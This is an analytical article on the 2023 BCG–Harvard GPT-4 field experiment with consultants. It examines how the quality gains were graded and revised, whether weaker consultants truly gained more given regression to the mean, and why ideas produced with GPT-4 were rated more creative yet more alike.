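# Skill leveling and homogenized ideas in the GPT-4 consulting experiment by Edward McFowland III and colleagues

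## The experiment and how its results were scored

In the spring of 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consulting firm, each set aside about five hours for exercises resembling their daily work. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4, then the most capable large language model available (a program that writes text in response to written instructions, or prompts). ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how such systems affect professional performance, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

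Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) released *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* as a Harvard Business School working paper in September 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Two of the findings concern differences between people as well as averages. Consultants who had done worse without AI gained more from it, and the ideas that consultants wrote with GPT-4 earned higher grades but resembled each other more. Both findings come from the same pair of tasks and rely on graders' judgment, so they depend heavily on how the tasks and the grading worked.

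### Who ran the study

The study has nine authors. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland III and Karim Lakhani are at Harvard Business School, Ethan Mollick is at the Wharton School, Hila Lifshitz is at Warwick Business School and Katherine Kellogg is at MIT. The other three, Saran Rajendran, Lisa Krayer and François Candelon, worked for BCG.

McFowland is an assistant professor who develops statistical machine-learning methods, especially for detecting anomalous patterns and for causal inference. According to the journal article's contribution statement, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani established the collaboration, designed the experiment, and led the analysis and writing, while McFowland contributed "variable construction" and took part in all analyses. Variable construction means turning raw material, here thousands of written answers and chat logs, into quantities that a statistician can compare.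 Almost everything of interest in this study is a constructed variable, including a consultant's skill, the quality of a memo, and the similarity of two ideas.

BCG collected the data and passed them to the academics for analysis, and Lakhani was advising the firm on AI strategy when the working paper came out. Preregistration offers some protection against bias. Before the analysis, the team publicly registered the design, experimental conditions, outcomes and main analytical approaches, but not a detailed description of the tasks.

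### A new drink, then a new shoe

Of the 852 BCG consultants who volunteered by answering an enrollment survey, 758 completed the experiment, or about 7 percent of the firm's consultants at their level. They were junior at BCG, with up to four years of work experience on average according to the firm, but highly skilled compared with most workers. Random assignment makes the groups within the experiment comparable, but it doesn't make volunteers at an elite firm representative of office workers.

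The team gave 385 of them a product-innovation exercise, and the two findings about skill and similarity come from this group. The exercise began with an assessment task, which everyone did without AI in 30 minutes. Participants imagined working for a beverage company whose boss wanted a new product. They had to answer five questions:

1. Give at least ten ideas for a drink in underserved markets.
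2. Pick the best one and explain the choice.
3. Describe a prototype in a paragraph.
4. List the steps to a launch.
5. Consider at least four names and explain the one chosen.

Participants then did the experimental task, which gave them 90 minutes to answer 18 questions, this time for a footwear company. The first five questions repeated the drink questions with a shoe in place of the drink, so the first task is a sensible measure of skill at the second. The remaining questions were about bringing the shoe to market. Participants divided customers into segments, wrote slogans, planned a focus group, listed competitors, and drafted a 500-word memo and a press release. The last question asked for the outline of a 2,500-word magazine article. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the questions covered nearly all of its process for developing a shoe, leaving out only a check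 on how the product would fit an existing range.

For this second task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, balanced on gender, office location, time at the firm, native English speaker status and openness to innovation. The control group of 130 people continued without AI, 129 people got GPT-4, and 126 got GPT-4 and an overview of how to write effective prompts. The overview consisted of videos and documents. By BCG's account, it took about 30 minutes and included practice on the task participants had just finished. Both AI groups had a chat tool that BCG had built on GPT-4 with default settings and that logged every prompt and response. Using it was optional, but 97.6 percent of those with access used it at least once.

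Participants who made an honest effort earned a credit toward their annual bonus, unless they performed in the bottom 5 percent. Supervisors heard about the top 20 percent. Working faster brought no reward, because the system kept everyone on the task for the full 90 minutes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that results could be quite different in workplaces that pay for speed, such as call centers.

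### Grading answers that have no right answer

Ideas for a new shoe can't be marked right or wrong, so for the journal article the team hired ten MBA students from a top business school as graders. Three of them independently graded each answer from 1 to 10, without knowing who had used GPT-4. The rubric covered creativity, analytical thinking, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question. The researchers averaged the three grades for each answer, then averaged across all the questions a participant had answered to get one quality score per person.

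A skipped question does not lower this score, because completion is measured separately. This could distort the comparison if people without AI skipped different questions from people with it. The researchers therefore also analyzed each of the 18 questions separately and found consistent results across all of them.

The grades for any single answer can be trusted only to a limited extent. The ten graders differed in severity, with average grades ranging from 4.0 to 7.1. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that counts such differences as disagreement, averaged a modest 0.34 across the questions. A second measure, which adjusts for graders' severity and penalizes large gaps more than small ones, was 0.81. But a participant's quality score is based on as many as 54 grades, so much of the noise in individual grades should cancel out.

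A more serious worry is that graders may have mistaken GPT-4's smooth writing for quality. To try to rule this out, the team adjusted for the number of spelling and grammar errors, which left the effect of AI virtually unchanged. It also brought in new graders, whom the journal article calls shoe design experts; they were students of product or industrial design with experience in footwear. When three of them graded all 18 questions, with two grades for nearly every answer, the advantage of the AI groups grew to 36 and 39 percent. But when five such graders rated the shoe ideas one at a time, for creativity alone, it shrank to about 12 and 14 percent. A tidy list of ten ideas with reasons attached may impress a reader more than each idea does alone, so the smaller figures are important for judging the ideas themselves.

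The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the responses, instructing it to act as a harsh but fair writing professor. It graded much more leniently than the humans, giving the control group an average of 7.10, where the MBA students gave 4.38. In GPT-4's grades, the AI groups beat the control group by 1.22 and 1.35 points, close to the human figures of 1.31 and 1.48. But those gains amount to only 17 and 19 percent, because GPT-4's baseline was higher. The headline percentages therefore depend partly on how strict the graders were. GPT-4's grades are also a weak check on bias, since GPT-4 had helped write some of the text it was grading. BCG did rely on them to compare performance on the drink task with performance on the shoe task, because different people might have graded a participant's two tasks.

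### The average effects

In the journal article, human graders gave the control group an average quality score of 4.38, the group with GPT-4 alone 5.68, and the group with GPT-4 and the overview 5.86. The two AI groups together scored about 32 percent higher than the control group. The article's test statistics also allow a comparison that does not depend on the grading scale. They imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 and the overview would outscore a randomly chosen consultant from the control group about 98 percent of the time. For consultants with GPT-4 alone, the figure is about 93 percent.

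The AI groups also completed 12.2 percent more of the tasks in relative terms. The control group finished 82 percent of the questions, and the AI groups finished 91 and 93 percent. The AI groups also worked 25.1 percent faster. Since nobody could leave early, the researchers measured speed as the time a participant took to reach the final question. On average, this took the control group about 84 of its 90 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for the group with GPT-4 alone and 65 for the group that also received the overview. A typical consultant without AI therefore had about six minutes left for the final question, which asked for an outline of a long article. Part of the difference in quality may come from time pressure, which GPT-4 relieved, and in that case the difference would be smaller under a looser deadline.

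The other 373 participants worked on a business case that BCG and the researchers had chosen to be too hard for GPT-4, because the right answer depended on details in interview notes that were missing from the accompanying spreadsheet. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI.

The experiment tested GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023. On the day the working paper came out, Mollick correctly warned in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that much better tools would soon be available to anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, note that AI systems went from solving 4.4 percent of the problems on a standard programming test in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. They also cite a 2025 finding that the systems of that time could match or outperform up to 47 percent of industry professionals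 on a set of economically valuable tasks. The effect sizes from the BCG experiment are therefore too dated to predict what a current model would add to a consultant's work.

### Why 40 percent became 32

The 2023 working paper reported a larger gain in quality, more than 40 percent, and both BCG and One Useful Thing repeated the 40 percent figure. The later version used different human grades for the same answers from the consultants.

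| | Working paper, September 2023 | Journal article, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders per answer | Two | Three |
| Who graded | BCG staff or MBA students | Ten MBA students |
| Average quality, control group | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| Gain with GPT-4 alone | 1.56 points (38%) | 1.31 points (29.9%) |
| Gain with GPT-4 and overview | 1.75 points (42.5%) | 1.48 points (33.9%) |
| Same gains on GPT-4's own grades | 1.22 and 1.35 points | 1.22 and 1.35 points |
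| Additional tasks completed | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Time saved | 25.1% | 25.1% |

The rows that did not depend on human graders did not change. In the other rows, the newer grades were higher for the control group and showed a smaller gap between it and the AI groups. The higher baseline alone would have lowered the average gain from about 40 percent to about 38 percent. The rest of the drop, about six percentage points, reflects the smaller gap.

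The 32 percent figure is the better one to quote because it rests on more grades per answer and BCG's own staff no longer took part in the grading. But changing the graders alone reduced the headline effect by about a fifth, and the design students' grades then brought it most of the way back up. The direction of the effect is beyond reasonable doubt, but its size is uncertain by several percentage points in either direction. The two versions also differ in their estimates of how much the weaker and stronger consultants gained.

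## Who gained most from GPT-4

In the working paper's abstract, Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported that consultants who scored in the bottom half on the assessment task improved by 43 percent with AI, while those in the top half improved by 17 percent. The journal article repeats the comparison with newer grades in a bar chart. Its text gives no percentages, but the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard puts them at 31 percent for the bottom half and 11 percent for the top half.

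The published data show that both the weaker and the stronger half of the consultants gained a great deal from GPT-4. It is much less certain that the weaker half gained more. Its percentage gain was almost three times as large, but the percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, not with similar people who worked without AI, and this exaggerates the difference between the halves.

### How the researchers got the percentages

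The researchers split the 255 consultants who had GPT-4 for the shoe task into a top half and a bottom half by their scores on the drink task. For each half, they compared the average score on the shoe task with the average score on the drink task. They did not use the control group in this comparison.

The "top" performers are therefore about half of all the AI users. One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, the newsletter post in which Mollick presented the study, is easy to misread as describing a smaller group, because it contrasts "the consultants who scored the worst" with "the top consultants". Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that the results may differ for more experienced managers.

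A third-party summary, Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gives bar heights from the journal article's chart. In its figures, the bottom half rose from 4.37 to 5.72 and the top half from 5.34 to 5.82. The final scores look right because they average 5.77, the same as the article's average for all AI users. The 5.34 is probably a misreading of 5.24, because a rise from 5.34 to 5.82 is only 9 percent. With that correction, the gap between the halves shrank from about 0.87 points to about 0.10. The gap also shrank in the working paper's grades, from 22 percent to 4 percent, according to One Useful Thing's *Everyone is above average*.

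The percentages fell between the two versions, but the AI users' average score on the shoe task hardly changed (5.75 in the working paper, 5.77 in the journal article), so the drink scores must have gone up. The size of each half's gain therefore depends partly on how generously graders scored the drink ideas, which has nothing to do with GPT-4.

### Why these are not effects of AI

Random assignment makes it possible to check whether a before-and-after comparison measures the effect of AI. If it did, the gain for both halves together should match the difference between the AI users and the control group. The gain falls well short of that difference in both versions.

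| | Working paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half, compared with its own drink score | 43% | 31% |
| Top half, compared with its own drink score | 17% | 11% |
| Both halves together (calculated from the rows above and the starting gap) | about 28% | about 20% |
| AI users, compared with the control group | about 40% | about 32% |

The likely explanation is that people without AI scored lower on the shoe task than on the drink task. In the journal article's grades, the AI users' baseline average on the drink task was about 4.8. Because of random assignment, the control group should have averaged about the same, yet it scored only 4.38 on the shoe task. The tasks differed in length and content, and perhaps in who graded them, which may have lowered the scores. The drink score is therefore too high a baseline, and using it understates how much GPT-4 helped everyone.

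Regression to the mean causes a different problem, because it affects the two halves in opposite directions. It is the tendency of people with extreme scores on one imperfect test to score closer to average on the next. Some consultants landed in the bottom half on the drink task because they were weaker at this kind of work, but others just had a bad half hour or a harsh grader. Such bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so the bottom half as a whole should do relatively better next time. The top half should do relatively worse, since it includes people who were lucky.

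The size of this effect depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second, and 1 means that it predicts the second perfectly. Suppose the correlation is 0.4, the scores are equally spread out on both tests, and the two halves are one point apart on the first test. On the second test, they should be only 0.4 points apart, even if nobody has learned anything or received any help.

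Readers of One Useful Thing raised this objection in the comments when the working paper came out. One suggested splitting the control group the same way to see whether its bottom half improved too. The chart in the journal article still shows only the AI users.

### What the published numbers imply

A regression on all 385 participants helps to estimate how much of the narrowing would have happened anyway. This statistical model estimated how shoe-task scores changed with drink-task scores, holding AI access and personal background constant. One extra point on the drink task predicted only 0.17 extra points on the shoe task in the journal article, and 0.16 in the working paper, so a consultant's drink score was a weak guide to their shoe score.

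Neither version applies this number to the two halves. If the halves start 0.87 points apart and each point of that gap predicts a 0.17-point gap later, they should finish about 0.15 points apart. The AI users' halves finished about 0.10 points apart, which is hardly different.

This doesn't quite settle the matter, because two thirds of the people behind the 0.17 figure had GPT-4. If AI weakened the link between the two scores, the figure for the control group alone would be higher. The gap among AI users suggests that, for them, each extra point on the drink task went with about 0.11 extra points on the other score. For the average across everyone to be 0.17, the control group's figure would have to be about 0.3, and its two halves would have finished about a quarter of a point apart. Even then, about 0.6 of the 0.77 points by which the gap narrowed would have disappeared without AI, and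 GPT-4 would account for the rest.

The final scores also give reason to doubt that GPT-4 made consultants' performance more equal overall, because they were more spread out among consultants with GPT-4 than in the control group. The standard deviation was 0.45 in the control group, 0.52 among those with GPT-4 and the overview, and 0.61 among those with GPT-4 alone. As a share of each group's average score, it was about 10, 9 and 11 percent respectively, which also shows no clear narrowing.

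GPT-4 could still have reduced the advantage of people who were good at the drink task while creating new differences, because some consultants may have been better at using it. That would fit the smaller spread among those who received the overview of prompting, though the difference between the two AI groups could be chance.

### The missing test

A single regression would address the question directly:

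quality = a + b × AI + c × assessment + d × (AI × assessment)

Here "AI" is 1 for consultants with GPT-4 and 0 for the control group, and "assessment" is how far a consultant's drink score was above or below average. The number b is the effect of AI on an average consultant, and c is how much an extra point on the drink task was worth without AI. The important number is d, which is how much AI changed that worth. If d is negative, weaker consultants gained more from GPT-4 than stronger ones. Regression to the mean can't produce this result by itself, because it affects people with and without AI alike.

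The researchers have everything they need to run this test. The working paper describes the assessment task as a way to study how AI affects people of different skill levels. But the journal article's regressions leave out the last term, and its online appendix doesn't supply it. For the same reason, the published regressions don't show whether women, native English speakers or newcomers to the firm gained more than others. They include these characteristics only to adjust the average effect.

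The experiment is probably too small for the test to detect modest skill leveling with confidence. The 0.17 figure has a standard error of 0.058, and splitting the sample into people with and without AI would roughly double that, to about 0.12. The rough figures above, 0.11 with AI and 0.3 without, differ by a little under 0.2, which could easily be chance.

### Both halves gained a lot

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also stress that the top half received a significant boost. They are right, and the 11 percent figure almost certainly understates the boost.

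When a group is split into two equal halves, neither half can average more than one standard deviation above the whole group's average. The top half of the control group therefore averaged at most 4.83 on the shoe task, based on that group's average and standard deviation, however the group is split. The top half of the AI users averaged about 5.82, so GPT-4 raised the top half's scores by at least about 20 percent.

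Consultants in the bottom half on the drink task scored an average of about 5.72 with GPT-4, well above the 4.83 that the top half averaged without it. This result doesn't depend on regression to the mean. For a firm deciding whom to put on a task like this, it may matter more than which half gained most.

If a one-point difference on the drink task corresponded to about 0.3 points in the control group, the gains come to about 35 percent for the bottom half and 29 percent for the top half. The true gains may be equal, but these rough estimates are a better guide to GPT-4's effect than 31 and 11 percent.

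The halves might finish close together because many consultants submitted GPT-4's text with few changes, and the quality of such an answer depends less on the person submitting it.

### Other studies of who gains

Besides the BCG study, two experiments on writing support the case for skill leveling. Doshi and Hauser measured writers' creativity, then gave story ideas generated by AI to some of them and not to others. According to One Useful Thing, access to five ideas from GPT-4 "effectively equalizes the creativity scores across less and more creative writers." In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT erased half of the performance gap between good and bad writers.

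In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support agents doing their jobs. According to One Useful Thing, AI helped the bottom fifth of agents catch up with higher performers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the effects on the more skilled agents as negligible. This evidence is important because it comes from ordinary work rather than an exercise lasting a few hours.

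Choi and Schwarcz found an even sharper contrast among law students taking exams. Students near the bottom of the class improved enormously with GPT-4, while those at the top did slightly worse. But regression to the mean would also produce this pattern, so the result is persuasive only if similar students without AI did not show it.

The clearest counterexample comes from Kenya, where Otis and colleagues gave small-scale entrepreneurs access to advice from generative AI. In the journal article, they report no overall effect. Stronger entrepreneurs benefited from the advice, while weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it.

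The nature of the work may explain the difference. GPT-4 could write the consultant's memo or slogan that graders judged. An entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business and then carry it out, and AI may leave both tasks to the entrepreneur. If so, skill leveling is more likely where AI can produce the finished work than where people must choose among its suggestions and carry them out.

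All of these studies tested systems that were available by early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones. In 2023, Mollick suggested two ways the pattern could change. AI might become an "escalator" that lifts everyone while leaving their relative positions much the same, perhaps because better systems would help top performers more. Or it might become a "kingmaker" that gives enormous gains to a few people who are unusually good at working with it. The wide spread of scores among BCG's AI users is compatible with a mild version of the "kingmaker" possibility.

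### Better output is not the same as more skill

The experiment ended with the shoe task and did not include a third task without AI, so there is no evidence that the bottom half became any better at developing products. At most, GPT-4 leveled the work people produced while using it.

In a later experiment at the same firm, consultants with generative AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those without it to choose and correctly apply machine-learning methods (BCG, 2024). But they lost the added capability once they lost the tool, and the firm warned that doing a task with AI doesn't mean learning to do it. Consultants with AI were also more likely to be misled on a question about statistics.

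Nearly all the BCG consultants with access to GPT-4 used it, but not everyone in an ordinary workplace would. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that when workers can choose, early adopters are disproportionately male and confident with technology, and AI can then widen existing gaps in skill and between men and women. In the experiment, having GPT-4 raised scores on the shoe task by about 1.4 points, while the stronger and weaker halves of the control group can't have differed by more than 0.9 points. On work like this, the gap between people who use AI and people who don't could easily be larger than the existing gap in skill.

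## Why the ideas were better but more alike

The first question of the shoe task asked for at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at an underserved market or sport. Graders found the ideas from consultants with GPT-4 more creative, but those ideas were also more similar to one another. Both results can be true because creativity is a property of a single idea, so a hundred consultants could each hand in a good list even if the lists were almost identical.

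### How much better the ideas were

The best evidence on creativity comes from the five design students who rated individual shoe ideas for the journal article. Dell'Acqua and colleagues split all the lists into about 3,850 separate ideas, removed the participants' identities and shuffled the order. Each idea received four creativity ratings from 1 to 10. The students were told to disregard grammar and spelling, and they did not know that AI had played any part.

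Ideas from the control group averaged 4.04, so the AI groups' advantages of about 12 and 14 percent amount to roughly half a point. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance. Access to GPT-4 explains only about 1.5 percent of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the rest comes from disagreement among the students, but many ideas from people without AI were almost certainly better than many ideas from people with it.

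People may not want to buy a shoe even if it is creative. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) measured buyers' interest in a different set of products, all for college students and priced at 50 dollars or less. They compared 200 ideas that MBA students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with 200 from GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, interest among college-age Americans averaged 40.4 percent for the students' ideas, 46.4 percent for ideas GPT-4 produced from the same prompt, and 49.3 percent for ideas it produced when the prompt included six successful examples. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas.

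The same study tested whether GPT-4 just writes better pitches. When a language model rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, interest rose by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. GPT-4's advantage therefore probably came from the ideas themselves, at least compared with MBA students who know how to pitch. The result supports the BCG finding but doesn't replicate it, because Mollick is an author of both studies and GPT-4 worked without a human partner in this one.

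### Turning shoe ideas into numbers

Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain how they measured similarity in an appendix to the working paper. The method has four steps:

1. Split each participant's answer into its ten or so ideas.
2. Turn each idea into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Google designed this program to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, even if they have no words in common.
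3. Take the inner product of that vector with the vector of every idea from the other participants in the same group. This means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
4. Average all of these products to get one semantic similarity score per participant.

In symbols, the score of participant i is

s(i) = average of (a · b)

where a stands for each of the participant's own ideas and b for each idea from everyone else in the group.

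The encoder's vectors have a length of about 1, so the inner product is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning and lower when they have less in common. For someone in the control group, the score averages roughly 12,900 inner products, because each of the person's ten ideas is compared with about 1,290 ideas from 129 other people. A high score means that a person's ideas were typical of the group. It does not measure whether that person's ten ideas resembled each other.

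Terwiesch and colleagues used the same encoder on their product ideas. In their example, an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser have similar vectors, since both solve an ergonomic problem with a stand, while a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack is far from both. Ideas can be similar to each other and still be novel, because novelty compares an idea with products that already exist. For example, a group could come up with a hundred versions of the same highly novel shoe.

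As a benchmark, Dell'Acqua and colleagues also ran 100 independent ChatGPT sessions. They entered the shoe question as the prompt and treated each response as if a participant had submitted it. (The appendix labels these sessions "GPT Only", which elsewhere in the working paper means consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview.)

Consultants without AI had the least similar ideas, those with GPT-4 had more similar ones, and the simulated sessions produced the most similar. This is probably because GPT-4's answers vary less than people's do, and consultants who used it took over some of this sameness. Their different prompts, choices and additions seem to have kept their ideas somewhat more varied than the ones GPT-4 produced without them.

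The appendix shows the result as curves on a chart, and its text gives no average scores, effect size or significance test. A standard test would be unsuitable because it assumes independent scores, and each participant's score depends on everyone else's ideas. The ordering is clear, but the working paper doesn't establish how large the differences are.

### The 41 percent figure

In the same month, BCG published *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), which reported that the diversity of ideas was 41 percent lower among participants who used GPT-4 than in the control group. The percentage is hard to interpret because the article's text gives no formula for diversity.

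A natural measure of diversity would be 1 minus the average similarity. In an invented example, average similarity is 0.40 without AI and 0.65 with it. Diversity then falls from 0.60 to 0.35, or by about 42 percent, while similarity rises by about 62 percent. Both percentages describe the same change. So the 41 percent figure doesn't mean that the consultants had 41 percent fewer distinct ideas, and comparing it with percentages from other studies is risky.

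Candelon and colleagues also report that the control group's ideas and the AI users' ideas overlapped in meaning by less than 10 percent. That would be surprisingly low on the encoder's scale, since all the ideas are about shoes, so the figure may come from a different calculation. If it is roughly right, GPT-4 led consultants to different ideas from the ones they would have had without it, as well as narrowing the range.

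### Copying as the likely cause

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the result perhaps surprising, because one might expect a system with such broad knowledge to make people's ideas more varied. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the study on college products, offers the explanation that answers to the same prompt in separate sessions "all come from the same underlying distribution." Some ideas are much more probable than others under that distribution, so they keep coming up even though the model could produce many others. Consultants without AI draw on their own experiences of sports, jobs and sore feet, which differ from person to person.

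A toy calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose GPT-4 picks ten at random from its 30 most likely ideas, and each person picks ten at random from a pool of 300. Two GPT-4 lists will then share 3.3 ideas on average (10 × 10 / 30), and two human lists will share 0.33 (10 × 10 / 300). Despite this overlap, every GPT-4 list could be better than every human list.

The chat logs show that consultants submitted a great deal of GPT-4's text. The working paper measures this with a number it calls retainment:

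retainment = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn GPT-4's response into the submitted answer, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character or swaps two neighboring ones. The logs don't reliably link each response to a question, so the researchers compared each answer with every response the participant had received and used the closest match. A retainment of 1 means the answer is an exact copy of a response.

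The researchers averaged this number over each participant's answers, and the most common average was about 0.87. In a 1,000-character answer, that means about 130 changed characters, or some 20 words. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe this as essentially copying and pasting.

Retainment measures copied text, which is not quite the same as borrowed ideas, so it can mislead in both directions. Someone who copies a 500-character passage from a 2,000-character response gets only 0.25, although GPT-4 wrote every word. A person can also get a 1 after asking GPT-4 to polish their own idea.

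Consultants who received the overview of prompting kept even more of GPT-4's text. They may have learned to get answers worth keeping, or they may have come to trust GPT-4 more and check it less. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say they can't yet tell these explanations apart.

### Did copying raise the scores?

Participants with higher retainment also had higher scores. The working paper fits a straight line to the data:

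predicted score = 7.55 + 1.21 × retainment

The description of this analysis doesn't identify the grader, but it was probably GPT-4. A regression line of this kind always passes through the average of the data, so the average grade must be at least 7.55, the line's lowest value. In the working paper, human graders gave the AI users an average of only about 5.75. GPT-4 gave them about 8.5, which fits the line if average retainment was just under 0.8. If this inference is right, the result means that GPT-4 gave better grades to answers that were closer to its own text, which would be weak evidence that copying made the answers better.

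BCG's article similarly reports that participants fell by about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking with every 10 percent increase in divergence from GPT-4's draft. Candelon and colleagues say they relied on human grades for most of their analyses, so this may be stronger evidence. But nobody randomly assigned consultants to copy or edit. Some may have rewritten GPT-4's text when it was poor, in which case editing would be associated with low scores without causing them.

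Copying could explain why consultants' scores became more similar as well as their ideas. In a simple model, the quality of an answer is a weighted average of GPT-4's quality and the consultant's own:

quality = r × GPT-4's quality + (1 − r) × own quality

If r is 0.87, two consultants who are one point apart without AI would be 0.13 points apart with it. Their ideas would also become more alike, because most of each answer would come from the same model.

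The evidence for this model is mixed. Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4 dramatically reduced the variance in performance, as the model predicts. However, they used GPT-4's grades to compare the spread of scores on the two tasks. The human grades in the journal article were at least as spread out among AI users as in the control group. Consultants probably still differed in what they asked for and which responses they chose, and GPT-4's own answers may have varied in quality.

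The working paper doesn't report retainment separately for the bottom and top halves, so it is unknown whether copying explains their similar final scores. It also doesn't report whether the people who copied most had the most typical ideas. According to BCG's article, consultants who edited GPT-4's output didn't add much to the diversity of ideas. This may be because they mostly changed the wording and kept the underlying idea. Just seeing a model's suggestions may also be enough to pull people toward them, a conclusion that *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), itself an experiment on writing with AI, draws from earlier studies in which AI completed people's text.

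BCG's incentives may also have encouraged copying, because they rewarded consultants for the quality of their own answers and offered nothing extra for ideas that differed from a colleague's. The BCG experiment did not vary these rewards, so their effect is unknown. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* is, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to vary incentives when people write with generative AI.

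### One question, one model

The similarity result covers only the first of the 18 questions, so memos, slogans and press releases may have converged more or less than the shoe ideas did. The result also covers only one model, GPT-4 as of April 2023, with default settings. A company whose employees use several models would not necessarily get more variety, because different models also tend to give similar answers. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls this an "Artificial Hivemind" effect.

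The encoder may also score ideas as more alike because they are phrased alike. GPT-4 tends to present ideas in a uniform style, while one consultant might write three words and another a paragraph. A running shoe for amputees and a work shoe for nurses could therefore score as more alike than they are if both are described in GPT-4's style. To check for this in their study of college products, Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rewrite all the ideas in the same style and then measured their similarity again. They conclude that GPT-4's ideas were substantially less diverse than the students'. The working paper describes no such check.

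Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that GPT-4 may have made the average idea better and more typical without doing the same to each person's best idea, which is the one a company would develop. They add that some consultants may have used GPT-4 to make their ideas more varied, which a group average would not show.

The similarity result and retainment are not in the main text of the journal article, so the working paper is still the source to cite for both. Mollick, at least, has continued to use this kind of measure, in the study of college products.

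### Later studies found the same pattern

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found the same tradeoff in a story-writing experiment, which also supports skill leveling. Writers who received ideas from AI produced better stories, but the stories were more alike.

Meincke and colleagues later reanalyzed experiments in which people used ChatGPT for everyday creative problems, such as thinking of a gift. These experiments resemble the BCG design more than studies of AI working alone do. According to Knowledge at Wharton, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, and other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. One experiment showed no clear drop, so homogenization is common when people work with AI but doesn't happen every time.

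The broadest comparison is the meta-analysis by Terwiesch and colleagues, which combines their own data with data from three other studies and uses several measures of diversity. AI-generated ideas were significantly less diverse than human ones throughout, but the size of the difference ranged from small to very large. No single percentage can therefore describe how much diversity AI removes, and BCG's 41 percent is best treated as specific to its shoe question. The meta-analysis also compares AI's ideas with people's, so its results apply more to the 100 simulated sessions than to consultants who could choose and edit ideas.

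That distinction may matter less than it seems. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most research on homogenization has studied people who stay in charge of a task while AI assists them. The BCG consultants were formally in charge, but their typical retainment was 0.87, so many of them were closer to approving GPT-4's work than to writing with its help.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared models from different companies and generations and found that newer ones can produce more diverse ideas, but these are still less diverse than ideas from humans.

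## What more similar ideas cost an organization

Using GPT-4 can give a firm better but less varied ideas. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that this loss of variety could cause problems for organizations, though their experiment did not test whether it does. They cite *The Diversity Bonus* (2019) by Scott Page, a social scientist who studies how groups solve problems. They add that the best policy depends on what a firm produces. A firm that needs reliably good work can accept similar answers, while one that depends on new products may want to explore as widely as possible.

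Similar ideas could also be a disadvantage in a competition. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that if most applicants write their grant proposals with AI, someone who writes without it might succeed by being distinctive. This is plausible, but graders in the BCG experiment scored answers instead of choosing one winner, so their scores don't show how much being distinctive would help an applicant.

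### When a group pools its judgments

Suppose a firm averages several managers' forecasts of how well a shoe will sell. Their mistakes partly cancel if some guess too high and others too low. An identity that Page uses gives the exact amount:

group squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The group squared error is the squared distance between the average estimate and the true value. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and their own average. The identity is plain algebra, so it holds for any set of estimates. As an illustration, here are three invented sets of forecasts for a true value of 100:

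| Forecasts | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 110, 130 | 366.7 | 266.7 | 100 |
| 108, 110, 112 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 80, 100, 120 | 266.7 | 266.7 | 0 |

The managers in the second row are individually far more accurate than those in the first, but the group is no more accurate because everyone makes nearly the same mistake. If AI moved a firm from the first row to the second, checking the managers one by one would show a big improvement, yet the firm's forecast would still be 110. The forecast would also look more trustworthy than it is, because the range of 108 to 112 is so narrow. If the firm started in the third row instead, its managers would become more accurate individually, but its forecast would get worse.

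But disagreement isn't valuable in itself. If AI led everyone to forecast 101, the group would be almost exactly right with no variance. Similarity does harm when the error people share through AI is larger than the error that would be left after their individual errors cancelled out.

### When only the best idea counts

A company looking for a new shoe doesn't average its ideas. It develops one and drops the rest, so a hundred dull ideas cost it little if one more is brilliant. If quality follows a bell curve and every pair of ideas is equally correlated, the expected quality of the best of n ideas is

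expected best = mean + spread × √(1 − correlation) × m

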